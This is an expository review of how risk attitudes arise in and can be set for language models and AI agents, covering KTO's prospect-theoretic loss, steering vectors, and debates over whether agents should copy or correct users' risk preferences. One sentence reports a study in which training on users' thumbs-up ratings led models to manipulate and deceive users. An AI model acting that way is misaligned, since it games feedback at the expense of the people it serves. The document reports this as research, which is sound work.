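Prompting is the easiest way to change a model's risk attitude. Wang and colleagues found that prompts moved a model in the intended direction but did not produce a chosen degree of risk aversion. Adding examples of choices to the prompt gave unstable results.

Fine-tuning is more precise. The designer picks a utility function, uses it to choose between, say, thousands of lotteries, and trains the model to make the same choices. Wang and colleagues found this the most stable of the methods they tried, and Buchanan and Foster used it to make an open model closely match preset levels of risk tolerance. If fine-tuning can install a chosen risk attitude, its effect must depend on what the training examples reward, so there is no reason to expect all post-training to make models more cautious.

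Liu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For each invented persona, the preferred answer was a statement that matched the persona's risk attitude, such as a liking for safe investments. They report that this made the model's choices fit the personas better. But the models themselves had assigned those attitudes, and had classified men as far more risk-loving than women, so the training taught the model to apply its stereotypes more consistently. To serve actual users, a designer would need to measure their preferences instead.

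A model's risk attitude can also be changed without retraining. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, in three steps:

1. They had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying odds. After each choice they kept the winner and replaced the loser with a random new gamble, so the gambles that the model liked came up more often. This gave an estimate of how much it liked each one.
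2. They recorded the network's internal activity while it assessed each gamble, and used a regression to find the pattern of activity that best predicted those estimates.
3. They added this pattern, called a steering vector, to the network's activity while it made new choices, or subtracted it.

Adding the vector made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A vector built from the difference between words about risk and words about safety had little effect on the model's choices. Zhu and colleagues tested their method on four problems like those behind the fourfold pattern, and the vector could raise or lower risk-taking across them. That is useful for controlling general caution, but it doesn't produce human risk attitudes, which would require more risk-taking in two of the problems and less in the other two. The vector's existence also doesn't show whether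 the model's risk attitude came from pretraining or from raters.

### Isolating the raters' influence

Comparing finished models with each other or with people can show a resemblance but not its source. Testing a base model can show whether a pattern existed before post-training. Marks and Vollberg found that the base model Llama-3.1-405B already rated gains more intensely than losses, so post-training is unlikely to be the only cause of that pattern. They call the result preliminary, and it concerns reported feelings, not choices.

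To test the raters' influence directly, an experimenter could train three copies of one instruction-tuned model. Two would learn from feedback on the same pairs of answers, one from raters who had been strongly loss averse in earlier gambles and the other from raters who had been close to neutral. The third would learn from feedback on questions unrelated to risk. All three would then choose between new lotteries with random amounts, including small and large chances of both gains and losses.

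If only the first copy became loss averse, the raters' attitudes would be the likely cause. If the first two became equally cautious and the third did not, the caution would more likely come from something both groups of raters valued, such as careful advice. If all three changed in the same way, the training procedure would be the most likely cause.

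## What does a prospect-theoretic loss function do to a language model?

Some developers put prospect theory's curve into the formula used to train a language model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented the best-known method of this kind, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The formula determines how strongly each training example changes the model, but how the finished model chooses between gambles depends mainly on what the examples reward.

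KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, for example by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which KTO was designed to rival, needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Companies collect far more ratings of single answers than comparisons of this kind.

### The formula and its parts

A training loss is a number that training tries to make small, and it has nothing to do with losing money. For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO first calculates

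r = log(probability of y under the current model / probability of y under the reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy from before this stage of training. The training loss is then

good answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β × (r − z₀))]

bad answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r))]

with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the same logistic curve as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The log-ratio r takes the place of money. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely. In ordinary training on human feedback, the model maximises a learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The best policy raises an answer's probability more if its reward is higher, so the log-ratio gives the reward, up to a scale factor and an amount that depends only on the prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore call it an implied reward.

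The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the answers that the current model would give, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current model and the reference model. If the model makes good answers more likely only by drifting away from the reference model in general, z₀ rises too and the training loss barely falls. Generating answers to measure z₀ would be slow, so the program pairs prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averages the log-ratios of these pairs and replaces a negative average with zero.

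This shortcut may cause problems. *Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training, reports unstable rewards and gradients under KTO and suggests that the reference point may be the cause. The program also treats z₀ as a constant when it updates the model, although z₀ depends on the model. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that training therefore doesn't strictly minimise the stated formula.

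The logistic curve replaces prospect theory's power curve, which made training numerically unstable. Like the power curve, it is steepest at the reference point and flattens on both sides. A larger β makes it flatten sooner. The weights λ_D and λ_U replace the loss-aversion coefficient λ.

Suppose β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ is 2. A good answer with r = 12 is 10 above the reference point, so its training loss is 1 − σ(1), or 0.27. A bad answer with r = −6 is 8 below it, which is the right side for a bad answer, and its training loss is 1 − σ(0.8), or 0.31. Both started at 0.5, when the two models were identical. The table adds a good answer that the model has made far less likely, and shows how hard each example pushes on its answer's probability, relative to the maximum:

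| Answer | r | Training loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, now likelier | 12 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Bad, now less likely | −6 | 0.31 | 86% |
| Good, now far less likely | −38 | 0.98 | 7% |

The third example has the highest training loss but hardly affects the model, because the curve is nearly flat there. That helps if someone mislabelled the answer. If the label was right and the answer was hard to learn, the model learns little from an example it needed, a risk of KTO that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge.

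### A loss-averse formula without loss aversion

KTO's weights for good and bad answers are both 1 by default, so bad answers count no more than good ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that in KTO a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up, but it lists the same defaults. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend that, when there are equal numbers of good and bad answers, the good ones get between 1 and 1.5 times the weight of the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest weighting bad answers more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

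Making bad answers count double, a weighting close to the human λ of 2.25, lowered the model's score from 53.5 to 47.0 on GSM8K, a set of math problems, and from 52.6 to 30.5 on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of hard reasoning tasks. Making good answers count double also lowered both scores, to 43.0 on GSM8K and 45.3 on BBH.

Even with unequal weights, KTO's formula differs from prospect theory, which applies λ to any outcome below the reference point. KTO chooses the weight by the answer's label, so a good answer gets λ_D whether it is above or below z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the two schemes would coincide at the end of ideal training, when every good answer is above the reference point and every bad one is below it.

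### The claim about older methods

Ethayarajh and colleagues also claim that earlier methods already contained human-like biases, which would help explain their success. They define a "human-aware loss" as one that subtracts a reference point from an answer's implied reward and applies a non-decreasing function to the difference. They prove that DPO and the standard reinforcement learning algorithm PPO both fit this definition.

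In DPO, the rejected answer provides the reference point, and the value curve is log σ. The curve falls 1.6 times as far one unit below the reference point as it rises one unit above it, and 6.3 times as far at five units. This looks like loss aversion, but the curve never flattens as losses grow, so it lacks the shape behind the reflection effect.

The definition requires neither loss aversion nor any particular curvature, so a linear function qualifies. Membership in this family is therefore weak evidence that a method resembles human judgement.

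To test whether belonging to the human-aware family matters, they compared DPO and a simplified PPO, which belong to it, with two methods that don't. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion, and used GPT-4 to judge the models' answers against reference answers, many of them written by people. The human-aware methods did at least as well as the others at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. Only the 13 and 30 billion parameter Llama models trained with human-aware methods won at least half of their comparisons with the reference answers. The experiment can't establish that the human-like curve caused the difference, because it compared only two methods on each side and they differed in many other ways.

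The simplified PPO gave every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer a reward of −1. It matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. This suggested that labeling answers as good or bad might be enough to train a model, and KTO built on that idea.

### Does prospect theory explain KTO's results?

KTO matched or beat DPO across these model sizes when both followed ordinary fine-tuning on example answers. In a separate test with Mistral-7B, human judges preferred the KTO model's answer to the reference answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, compared with 62.1% for DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference that was not significant.

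A sceptic could credit the data format or the flattening curve instead of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues have evidence on both, from versions of a 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr. The last column averages six benchmarks:

| Training method | GSM8K | BBH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 39.7 |
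| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 38.1 |
| KTO, curve log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.4 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 29.7 |

The data format alone doesn't explain the advantage. KTO and DPO trained on the same answers, and KTO stayed ahead even when it saw only one answer from each pair, which halved its data. Standard KTO did worse than DPO on one of the six benchmarks, a question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and raised λ_D to compensate.

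The curve seems to matter much more. Replacing it with DPO's log σ, which keeps producing large updates on examples that the model gets badly wrong, removed nearly all of KTO's average lead. This fits prospect theory, whose curve also flattens as losses grow, but it fits equally well with the non-psychological explanation that a flattening curve limits the damage from mislabelled examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues give this second explanation as one reason for KTO's success.

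*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) strengthens the sceptic's case. Its method trains the model to classify answers as good or bad, using log σ and no prospect theory. A plain version did worse than DPO. Subtracting a baseline from the implied reward greatly improved the results, and the method then beat DPO in two of the tested combinations of model and data. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes this baseline as the average implied reward of good and bad answers. On one of the same datasets, KTO achieved about half of DPO's improvement.

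Together, these experiments support some kind of reference point, but their results conflict on whether the curve has to flatten among losses. Neither supports loss aversion. KTO's later uses don't depend on human feelings either. *Step-KTO* (2025) labels mathematical solutions by checking whether the final answer is correct, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the method to feedback from running code.

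### Adding perceived probability

KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) tries to add it back. Models usually learn more from answers they generate during training than from a fixed dataset, and the paper argues that this is because those answers better match people's sense of what the model is likely to produce.

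They proposed two changes to an existing method:

1. Every few steps, replace the reference model with the current model as it was one step earlier.
2. Before calculating the training loss, limit each token's probability ratio between the two models to a range, here 0.22 to 4.48.

They tested these changes on Llama3-8B-Instruct with KTO, DPO and GRPO, a variant of PPO. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that beat those of a GPT-4 model, corrected for answer length. The uncorrected figures are in brackets.

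| Method | Fixed data | Fixed data with both changes | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

With the length correction, the two changes closed the gap between training on fixed and fresh data. Without it, KTO hardly improved, and its answers became about 15% shorter. KTO had no advantage over DPO here, although two of KTO's inventors helped run the test. The results also depended on the fixed dataset, since a 27-billion-parameter model trained with DPO matched the fresh-data score of about 66% on one but reached only 56% on another.

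The connection between clipping and probability weighting is loose. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh first derive a rule that drops tokens at random, using a Beta distribution with shape parameters γ and 1, where γ ≤ 1 is the human weighting parameter. They then allow both shape parameters to vary and show that the rule becomes the kind of clipping used in PPO and GRPO as both grow without bound. Since γ then no longer has a human value, the proof doesn't show that clipping imitates the way people distort probabilities.

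Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which is more like resetting a reference point than weighting probabilities. The changes also helped in mathematics, where an answer is correct regardless of how anyone perceives it. A small model that received new training answers 64 times less often reached the same 59.3% accuracy as one trained on fresh answers. The method saves computing time, as GRPO trained more than six times faster on fixed data than on fresh data. However, a purely technical explanation would account for these results just as well.

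### A loss-averse formula is not a loss-averse agent

Lepel and Barakat's CPT agent applies the curve to its own total reward, so changing λ can change which gamble it takes. KTO applies the curve to the change in an answer's probability, so the amounts in a gamble described in the prompt don't enter the formula. Suppose a prompt offers a choice between a sure 50 and a coin flip for 120. Whatever the values of β and the weights, KTO makes the answer "take the flip" more likely if a rater marks it as good and less likely if the rater marks it as bad.

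This difference also explains how DPO can be called both risk-neutral and human-like. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) calls DPO risk-neutral because it considers only the average reward, while Ethayarajh and colleagues group DPO with the human-like methods. "Risk-neutral" here refers to how the model should treat uncertain rewards, and "human-like" refers to the curve applied to training examples.

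Other experiments also suggest that changes in a model's behavior come from the training data. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) used repeated rounds of KTO on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and attributes the manipulation it observed to imperfect feedback, not to KTO. When Wang and colleagues used DPO to teach a model choices between lotteries, its answers to a risk questionnaire changed more on financial questions than on questions about health, ethics, recreation and social life.

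Unequal weights could still affect risk-taking indirectly, when the same answer gets mixed labels. If a share p of the labels are good, KTO pushes the answer's probability up only if

p × λ_D > (1 − p) × λ_U

The threshold for p is 50% with equal weights and 69% with λ_U at 2.25 and λ_D at 1. Suppose users give a thumbs-up when a recommended bet wins and a thumbs-down when it loses. With the unequal weights, the model would become less likely to recommend a bet that wins 60% of the time, even if each win were ten times as large as each loss. That would be a crude kind of loss aversion, but it requires both unequal weights and labels that depend on how the bet turned out.

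### The missing measurement

There seems to be no published test of how KTO-trained models choose between gambles. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning, coding and conversation. An experimenter could train four copies of one model on the same good and bad answers, none of them about risk. The loss function would weight good and bad answers equally for one copy, give bad answers 2.25 times the weight for another, do the reverse for a third, and use a straight line instead of the logistic curve for the fourth. Each copy would then choose between random lotteries with small and large chances of gains and losses, and between bets that mix gains with losses. Reading the probabilities each copy assigns to the options, as Buchanan and Foster did, would reveal shifts too small to change its final choice.

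A second round would add questions about gambles, with labels that favour the bet for half of the copies and the sure amount for the other half. If the formula matters little, copies with the same labels should make similar choices despite their different weights. A third round would label each bet by whether it won. In that round, heavier weights on bad answers should make a model more cautious.

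The experimenter would also have to check that every copy can still calculate an expected value, because a model that has become worse at arithmetic may turn down good bets without being any more averse to losses. Liu, Yang and Tam found no significant change in general knowledge after training their models on risk attitudes, but BBH scores fell sharply when bad answers counted double, so the weighting alone can damage reasoning.

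## Should agents copy human risk attitudes or correct them?

A designer can build prospect theory into an agent for three purposes. A self-driving car might use it to predict what the driver in the next lane will do. It might use its passenger's loss aversion and probability weighting to choose her route. Or its designer might train it to maximise the CPT value of its own score, whatever the passenger wants.

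A model used to predict human choices only needs to be accurate. Kwon and colleagues' robot arm worked better with people when its predictions accounted for their caution, which didn't require making the robot cautious or judging the caution to be right. Giving an agent such preferences of its own is harder to justify, because its gains and losses are only numbers in a program. A delivery robot that takes dangerous shortcuts because it is behind its target isn't following any person's attitude to risk. The dispute is mainly about agents that act for someone else.

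### Serving people as they judge outcomes

Prashanth and colleagues argue that a system should produce the results that the people it serves prefer. If drivers mind one very long delay more than many short ones, minimising the average delay is the wrong goal for a traffic controller. This argument applies even if drivers' preferences are irrational, provided that those preferences should count.

They also argue that CPT protects against errors in the agent's model. In their example, the agent estimates that stock A has a 0.1% chance of gaining 10,000, while stock B gains 11 for certain. An agent that maximises the mean picks B, but if the true chance is 0.2%, it should have picked A. A CPT agent inflates the small chance and picks A either way.

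That helps only if the model's error is in the right direction. With the standard parameters, a CPT agent would still pick A if the chance were one in 18,000, when A gains 56 cents on average. The weighting moves the point at which errors matter without making the agent less sensitive to them.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent should follow its user's risk attitude out of respect for the user. They imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate takes the chance and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their values and the odds would send both to the fashionable restaurant, and Kate would have reason to complain.

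### Can it be rational to care about risk?

An expected-utility theorist would reply that Kate's caution must already be part of her utilities, or else it is a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects both options. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, she argues that a person has to decide how much weight to give to the worse and better ways a gamble could turn out, and that neither her utilities nor the probabilities settle this for her. For outcomes ordered from worst to best, Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is

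u(worst) + r(chance of second-worst or better) × [u(second-worst) − u(worst)] + …

and so on up to the best outcome. The function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of its utility.

This attitude can fit Allais's original choices. He offered a choice between a sure $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure million, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With r(p) = p² and the utility of nothing set to zero, both choices are correct for anyone who finds $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99 times as good as $1 million.

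In Buchak's formula, r has the same mathematical role as CPT's weighting function, but her argument covers much less than prospect theory. The formula ranks final outcomes, so it has no reference point, no extra weight for losses and no separate treatment of gains and losses. Someone who follows it can't take the sure 1,500 when the experimenter calls it a gain but gamble when it is called a loss, as many of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did. Her argument also concerns how much people care about outcomes whose odds they judge correctly, so it doesn't support weighting that comes from misjudging the odds.

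The difference can be large. Clatterbuck and colleagues list three bets that all have a mean of 4.5. The table shows the sure sum that two agents would find as good as each bet, one with r(p) = p² and a straight-line utility, the other with the standard CPT parameters:

| Bet | Agent with r(p) = p² | CPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of +10 or −1 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| Even chance of +1,000,010 or −1,000,001 | −500,000 | −223,000 |
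| One in a million chance of +5,499,999, otherwise −1 | −1 | 376 |

Both agents are cautious about the coin flips, but the CPT agent would pay hundreds for a lottery ticket that the other treats as worthless. The formula is unreliable at such low probabilities, so the 376 figure doesn't predict what people would pay. Still, a designer who copies all of prospect theory to respect a user's caution may also give the agent a preference for long shots.

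### What people disown on reflection

Kahneman and Tversky offered prospect theory as a description of how people choose, not as advice. In 1979 they wrote that people normally correct inconsistencies in their preferences once they notice them, but often have no opportunity to notice.

Framing effects are the clearest case for correcting human risk attitudes. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600. 72% chose the certain programme. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 certain deaths or a two in three chance of 600, 78% chose the gamble.

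Kunisetty and Ghosh (2026), in *Matching Markets meet Cumulative Prospect Theory*, motivate their CPT agents with a variant of the Asian disease problem, in which one programme saves 200 of 600 people for certain and the other has a 35% chance of saving all 600. They say the agent chooses the certain programme, as most people do, because of the weighting function. But the standard function gives a 35% chance a weight of 0.345, so weighting alone would value the gamble at 207 lives and favour it. The agent prefers the certain 200 only because the gain-loss curve flattens as the number of lives saved grows.

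With the full standard parameters, the agent also reverses its choice when the wording changes. If its records list lives saved, it values the gamble the same as saving 179 people for certain, so it takes the sure 200. If they list deaths, it treats the gamble as equivalent to 305 certain deaths and prefers it to 400 certain deaths. A health authority is unlikely to want its policy to depend on which of the two is recorded.

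Reflection doesn't always settle which answer is right, though. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people who compared the two versions often still felt drawn to a different answer in each, even though they wanted to be consistent. People are more willing to stand by the choices Allais described. Paul Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that many people kept such choices after reading the argument against them. So a designer can't assume that people would, on reflection, reject every departure from expected utility.

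### Recovering a utility from biased answers

An adviser or agent that uses expected utility on someone's behalf needs to know that person's utilities, and usually gets them by asking the person about gambles. If the person answers as prospect theory describes, those utilities will contain the person's biases. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) developed a method for removing these biases.

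They correct two standard methods of measuring people's utilities by asking them questions. For example, suppose a woman's utility is linear in money, but she chooses according to prospect theory's standard probability weighting and loss aversion. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of 100 is 1, her true utility for 50 is 0.5.

In the probability equivalence method, the adviser asks what chance of winning 100 would be as good as a sure 50. She says 79%. Expected utility would then imply that U, her utility for 50, is 0.79. But with the sure 50 in front of her, she treats it as her reference point, so winning the gamble is a gain and getting nothing is a loss. If p is the chance she names, her answer means that

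w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

and therefore

U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)]

With p = 0.79, this is 0.599 / (0.599 + 0.595), or 0.50.

In the certainty equivalence method, the adviser asks the client what sure sum would be as good as a 65% chance of 100. She says 50. Expected utility implies that her utility for 50 is 0.65. Because she names the sure sum herself, she has no fixed amount to lose and treats every outcome as a gain. The corrected utility is w⁺(0.65), which is also 0.50.

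Without the correction, the same woman seems to have two different utilities for the same money. Bleichrodt and colleagues took systematic discrepancies like this as evidence that the biases were affecting utility measurements, and the correction removed the discrepancies in their experiment. Their supplement also compares the methods after correcting for probability weighting alone. In the example above, that would still leave two different values, 0.60 and 0.50, so the correction for loss aversion is also needed.

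The correction can change what an agent does. If the woman can choose between a sure 50 and a 60% chance of 100, an agent that relies on her uncorrected 79% will take the 50, while one that uses the corrected utility will gamble.

But the result depends heavily on λ. If her λ were 1.31, the average from the reanalysis of raw data, her answer of 79% would imply a utility of 0.63 for the sure sum, so she would be right to refuse a 60% chance. An agent using the standard correction would take that gamble, against her interests. Estimates of λ vary so much between people and experiments that this could easily happen.

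Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the correction only when the adviser can't address the biases in an interactive session. A conversational agent usually can, so it could show the woman that her two answers conflict and ask which she stands by, instead of silently replacing both.

### Who decides what is a mistake?

A critic could call the correction paternalistic. The woman said she wanted a 79% chance before she would give up a sure 50, and the agent overruled her using a formula fitted to 25 students. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices like hers fit many combinations of preferences and biases, so her choices alone can't prove the agent right.

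Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to judge people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent, disagree about whether to correct those choices. Some try to work out what a person would choose without her biases. In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that her psychology distorts. Psychology gives little reason to believe that such an agent exists, and if it doesn't, the corrected utility may be the adviser's invention.

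Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the economists Harrison and Ross, who hold that judgements of people's welfare should recognise that people don't maximise expected utility. On that view, an agent that corrects for all probability weighting may discard an attitude that Buchak would regard as rational. The objection is much weaker against a correction for framing, because someone whose choice changes with the wording has given the agent conflicting instructions, and it has to disregard one.

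However, as Thoma (2022) points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately hers to make. Whether to bet her own savings is her choice, but how much risk her car may impose on pedestrians is not hers alone to decide, so she can't object to a fixed risk setting just because it differs from her own attitude.

### One hundred refused bets

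Thoma's main concern, which she calls the moral proxy problem, is whose decision an artificial agent is making. An agent that isn't itself morally responsible acts as a proxy for someone, who could be the individual user or a designer or regulator who controls many such agents. Either answer can be reasonable, but they lead to different attitudes to risk.

Consider a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. With the standard parameters, a CPT agent refuses it because the prize is below 274. The table shows how the same agent judges independent flips if it considers only the total:

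| Number of flips | Mean total | Chance of finishing behind | Sure sum judged as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | −8 |
| 10 | 500 | 17% | 286 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.04% | about 4,500 |

An agent that considers the flips one at a time refuses all 100 and earns nothing. With the same preferences and odds, it would accept all 100 if it treated them as a single decision.

People do the same. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down one such flip but said he would accept 100. Samuelson showed that this combination violates expected utility if the colleague would refuse a single flip at every level of wealth he might reach along the way. But the theory doesn't show which answer is wrong. In a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, also titled *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argued that this creates a dilemma for regulators, who have to decide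 which of people's conflicting attitudes to small and large risks to build into the agent.

Thoma argues that an agent acting as the user's proxy should follow considered human judgement about the individual choice, which is often risk averse, or at least let the user set its risk attitude. If the agent is a proxy for the designer or regulator, she argues, it should be risk neutral in each choice, because the total outcome across many choices will almost certainly be better. Her examples include trading agents and nursing robots that must decide whether a symptom justifies an alarm. She adds that the standard way of designing agents already implies risk neutrality, usually without anyone having decided whose proxy the agent should be.

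The argument for maximizing the total gain is strongest when one person faces all 100 flips, because her wins offset her losses. If 100 users each face one flip, they gain 5,000 between them on average, but about 50 of them lose 100 and get nothing from the others' wins. A designer who cites the total has to explain why those 50 should accept their losses. For some risks there is a good reason. If a risk-neutral setting in every car reduced total deaths, for example, each user would probably be safer too.

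The argument also holds only if the risks are independent. If 100 trading agents bet on the same piece of news, they all win or all lose. The mean is still 5,000, but there is an even chance of losing 10,000, so spreading the bet across users does not reduce the risk.

Agents can also affect each other's results. *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (LSE, 2021), a blog post by Thoma, notes that someone choosing a driving style for one car can't change how the other cars behave, while someone choosing for all of them can consider which combination is safest. Users might even prefer to give up control. Thoma cites an argument by Gogoll and Müller that if everyone can choose their car's ethical settings, each may pick a selfish one even though all would prefer that everyone picked a more altruistic one.

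### Calibrating an agent to its user

Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly distinguish proxy agents, which replicate their user's attitude to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits to get good outcomes. They compare these with people who act for others. A personal assistant works out with her employer how much risk to take, while a lawyer also has to follow her profession's rules, whatever the client wants.

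To build an agent that acts as a user's proxy, a developer needs to learn the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider adapting a model by having it imitate what the user does, follow instructions in a prompt, or learn from her stated preferences. All three approaches depend on good data. In standard laboratory methods, people choose between hypothetical lotteries, but these choices don't predict real ones well, and different methods can give different results for the same person. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting by classifying users into general types by risk attitude, which doesn't require the model to learn each user's preferences directly.

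A broad category such as "cautious with savings" seems sensible given how unstable estimates of λ are. It implies less precision than a λ of 1.955, and the user can understand it and change it. It also reveals less if it leaks. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (Krishnan, Le Cadre and Bušić, 2026) points out that risk attitudes and reference points are sensitive information, and proposes a way for agents to coordinate while sharing only aggregate information. A trader who knew that an agent naively replans under CPT could profit from its reversals.

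Matching an agent faithfully to its user's risk attitudes can be dangerous, because an agent that copies a reckless user will be reckless, and it may act faster and more often than the user could. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, ask whether developers should make caution the default and limit how much risk a user can choose. They argue that developers have duties to users and to society, and that reckless agents can expose developers to legal and reputational damage and to moral blame. They also warn of "responsibility gaps", in which an agent does harm and nobody can be held responsible.

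They propose sharing responsibility among users, developers and agents. Thoma thinks sharing it between users and developers is harder than it looks. Suppose the developer makes an investment agent risk neutral because that produces the best total across all users, and one user loses 100 on a flip she would have refused. It seems unfair to hold her responsible for a choice she didn't control and only the total can justify. If the agent instead copies her caution, the developer can be blamed for a policy that leaves users as a group 5,000 worse off on average.

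Thoma suggests that if designers estimate users' risk preferences but give users no way to change the setting, most of the responsibility may stay with the designers, even though the agent is meant to act for the user. The law may assign responsibility differently, and she cites German law, which holds individual users liable for damage caused by their cars' parking sensors.

### CPT learners among other agents

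Copying human attitudes could also put an agent at a disadvantage against agents without them. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* tested this in seven two-player games with two actions per player. It paired a standard Q-learning agent, a CPT learner with the standard parameters, and an "aware human" that knew the payoffs and assumed its opponent would act in the opponent's best interest. Each run lasted 50,000 rounds. The researchers compared reference points based on the CPT player's own past rewards, its opponent's past rewards, and the value that player expected from the game. In half of the settings, the learners could also base their choices on the previous two rounds.

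The table shows how the CPT learner did against the standard one in the five classic games:

| Game | Result for the CPT learner |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | both players defected |
| Matching pennies | ahead without memory, roughly even with it |
| Stag hunt | without memory, reached the better outcome under two of three reference rules |
| Battle of the sexes | never did better than its opponent |
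| Chicken | without memory, ahead under two of three reference rules |

The clearest harm was in battle of the sexes. Each player gets 3 if they coordinate on its own favourite option, 2 if they coordinate on the other's, and nothing otherwise. Without memory, and with a reference point based on past rewards, the CPT learner gave in only about 90% of the time, although its opponent always chose its own favourite. It therefore earned about 1.8 per round instead of the 2 it would have earned by always giving in. The researchers attribute this to the gain-loss curve, which flattens far from the reference point. Both options were so far above that point that the learner valued them almost equally.

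In the stag hunt, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both play safe. Without memory, two standard learners settled on playing safe, while most pairs that included a CPT player learned to cooperate. CPT is unlikely to be the main reason, because it changed the learner's choice in at most about 0.4% of decisions. The CPT learner also tracked how its opponent behaved, which the standard learner didn't do, and that could explain the difference. A fair test would compare the CPT learner with the same learner with the CPT formula switched off.

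The "aware human" doesn't test prospect theory either. It treats its opponent's reply as certain, which leaves no probabilities to weight, and its gain-loss curve never ranks a lower payoff above a higher one. It therefore makes the same choices as a player who maximises the payoff on the same assumption. In chicken, two "aware human" players crashed into each other indefinitely, losing 10 each per round, because each assumed that the other would swerve, not because of loss aversion.

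Overall, the researchers found no clear effect of CPT preferences on rewards. The study involved no people, and a learner's results often changed with its reference rule and memory, so the findings don't show that CPT preferences are generally a competitive disadvantage.

Kunisetty and Ghosh studied matching markets, in which several players compete for the same options, such as ride-hailing customers competing for drivers. Each option accepts the player it ranks highest, and the players learn from experience how good the options are. A matching is stable if no player and option prefer each other to their current partners. Because CPT overweights rare rewards, CPT players may rank the options differently from players who rank them by mean reward, and the market can then reach a different stable matching.

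Their algorithm has the players take turns trying the options, estimate the CPT value of each, and then match by a standard procedure in which players propose and options accept or reject. Kunisetty and Ghosh measure regret, the CPT value that a player loses while learning. Their upper limit on regret grows like

K × log T / Δ^(2/α)

where K is the number of options, T the number of rounds, Δ the smallest gap in value that the players need to detect, and α the exponent that describes how steep the weighting function is (1 for players who care about the mean, 0.61 for the standard function). As with estimating a single CPT value, the standard function makes small differences much more costly to detect. Manipulation becomes more costly as well. If an adversary can falsify rewards up to a known total, doubling that total doubles the corresponding term in the limit when α is 1, but roughly triples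 it when α is 0.61. An improved algorithm drops poor options early, which lowers the regret when there are many more options than players.

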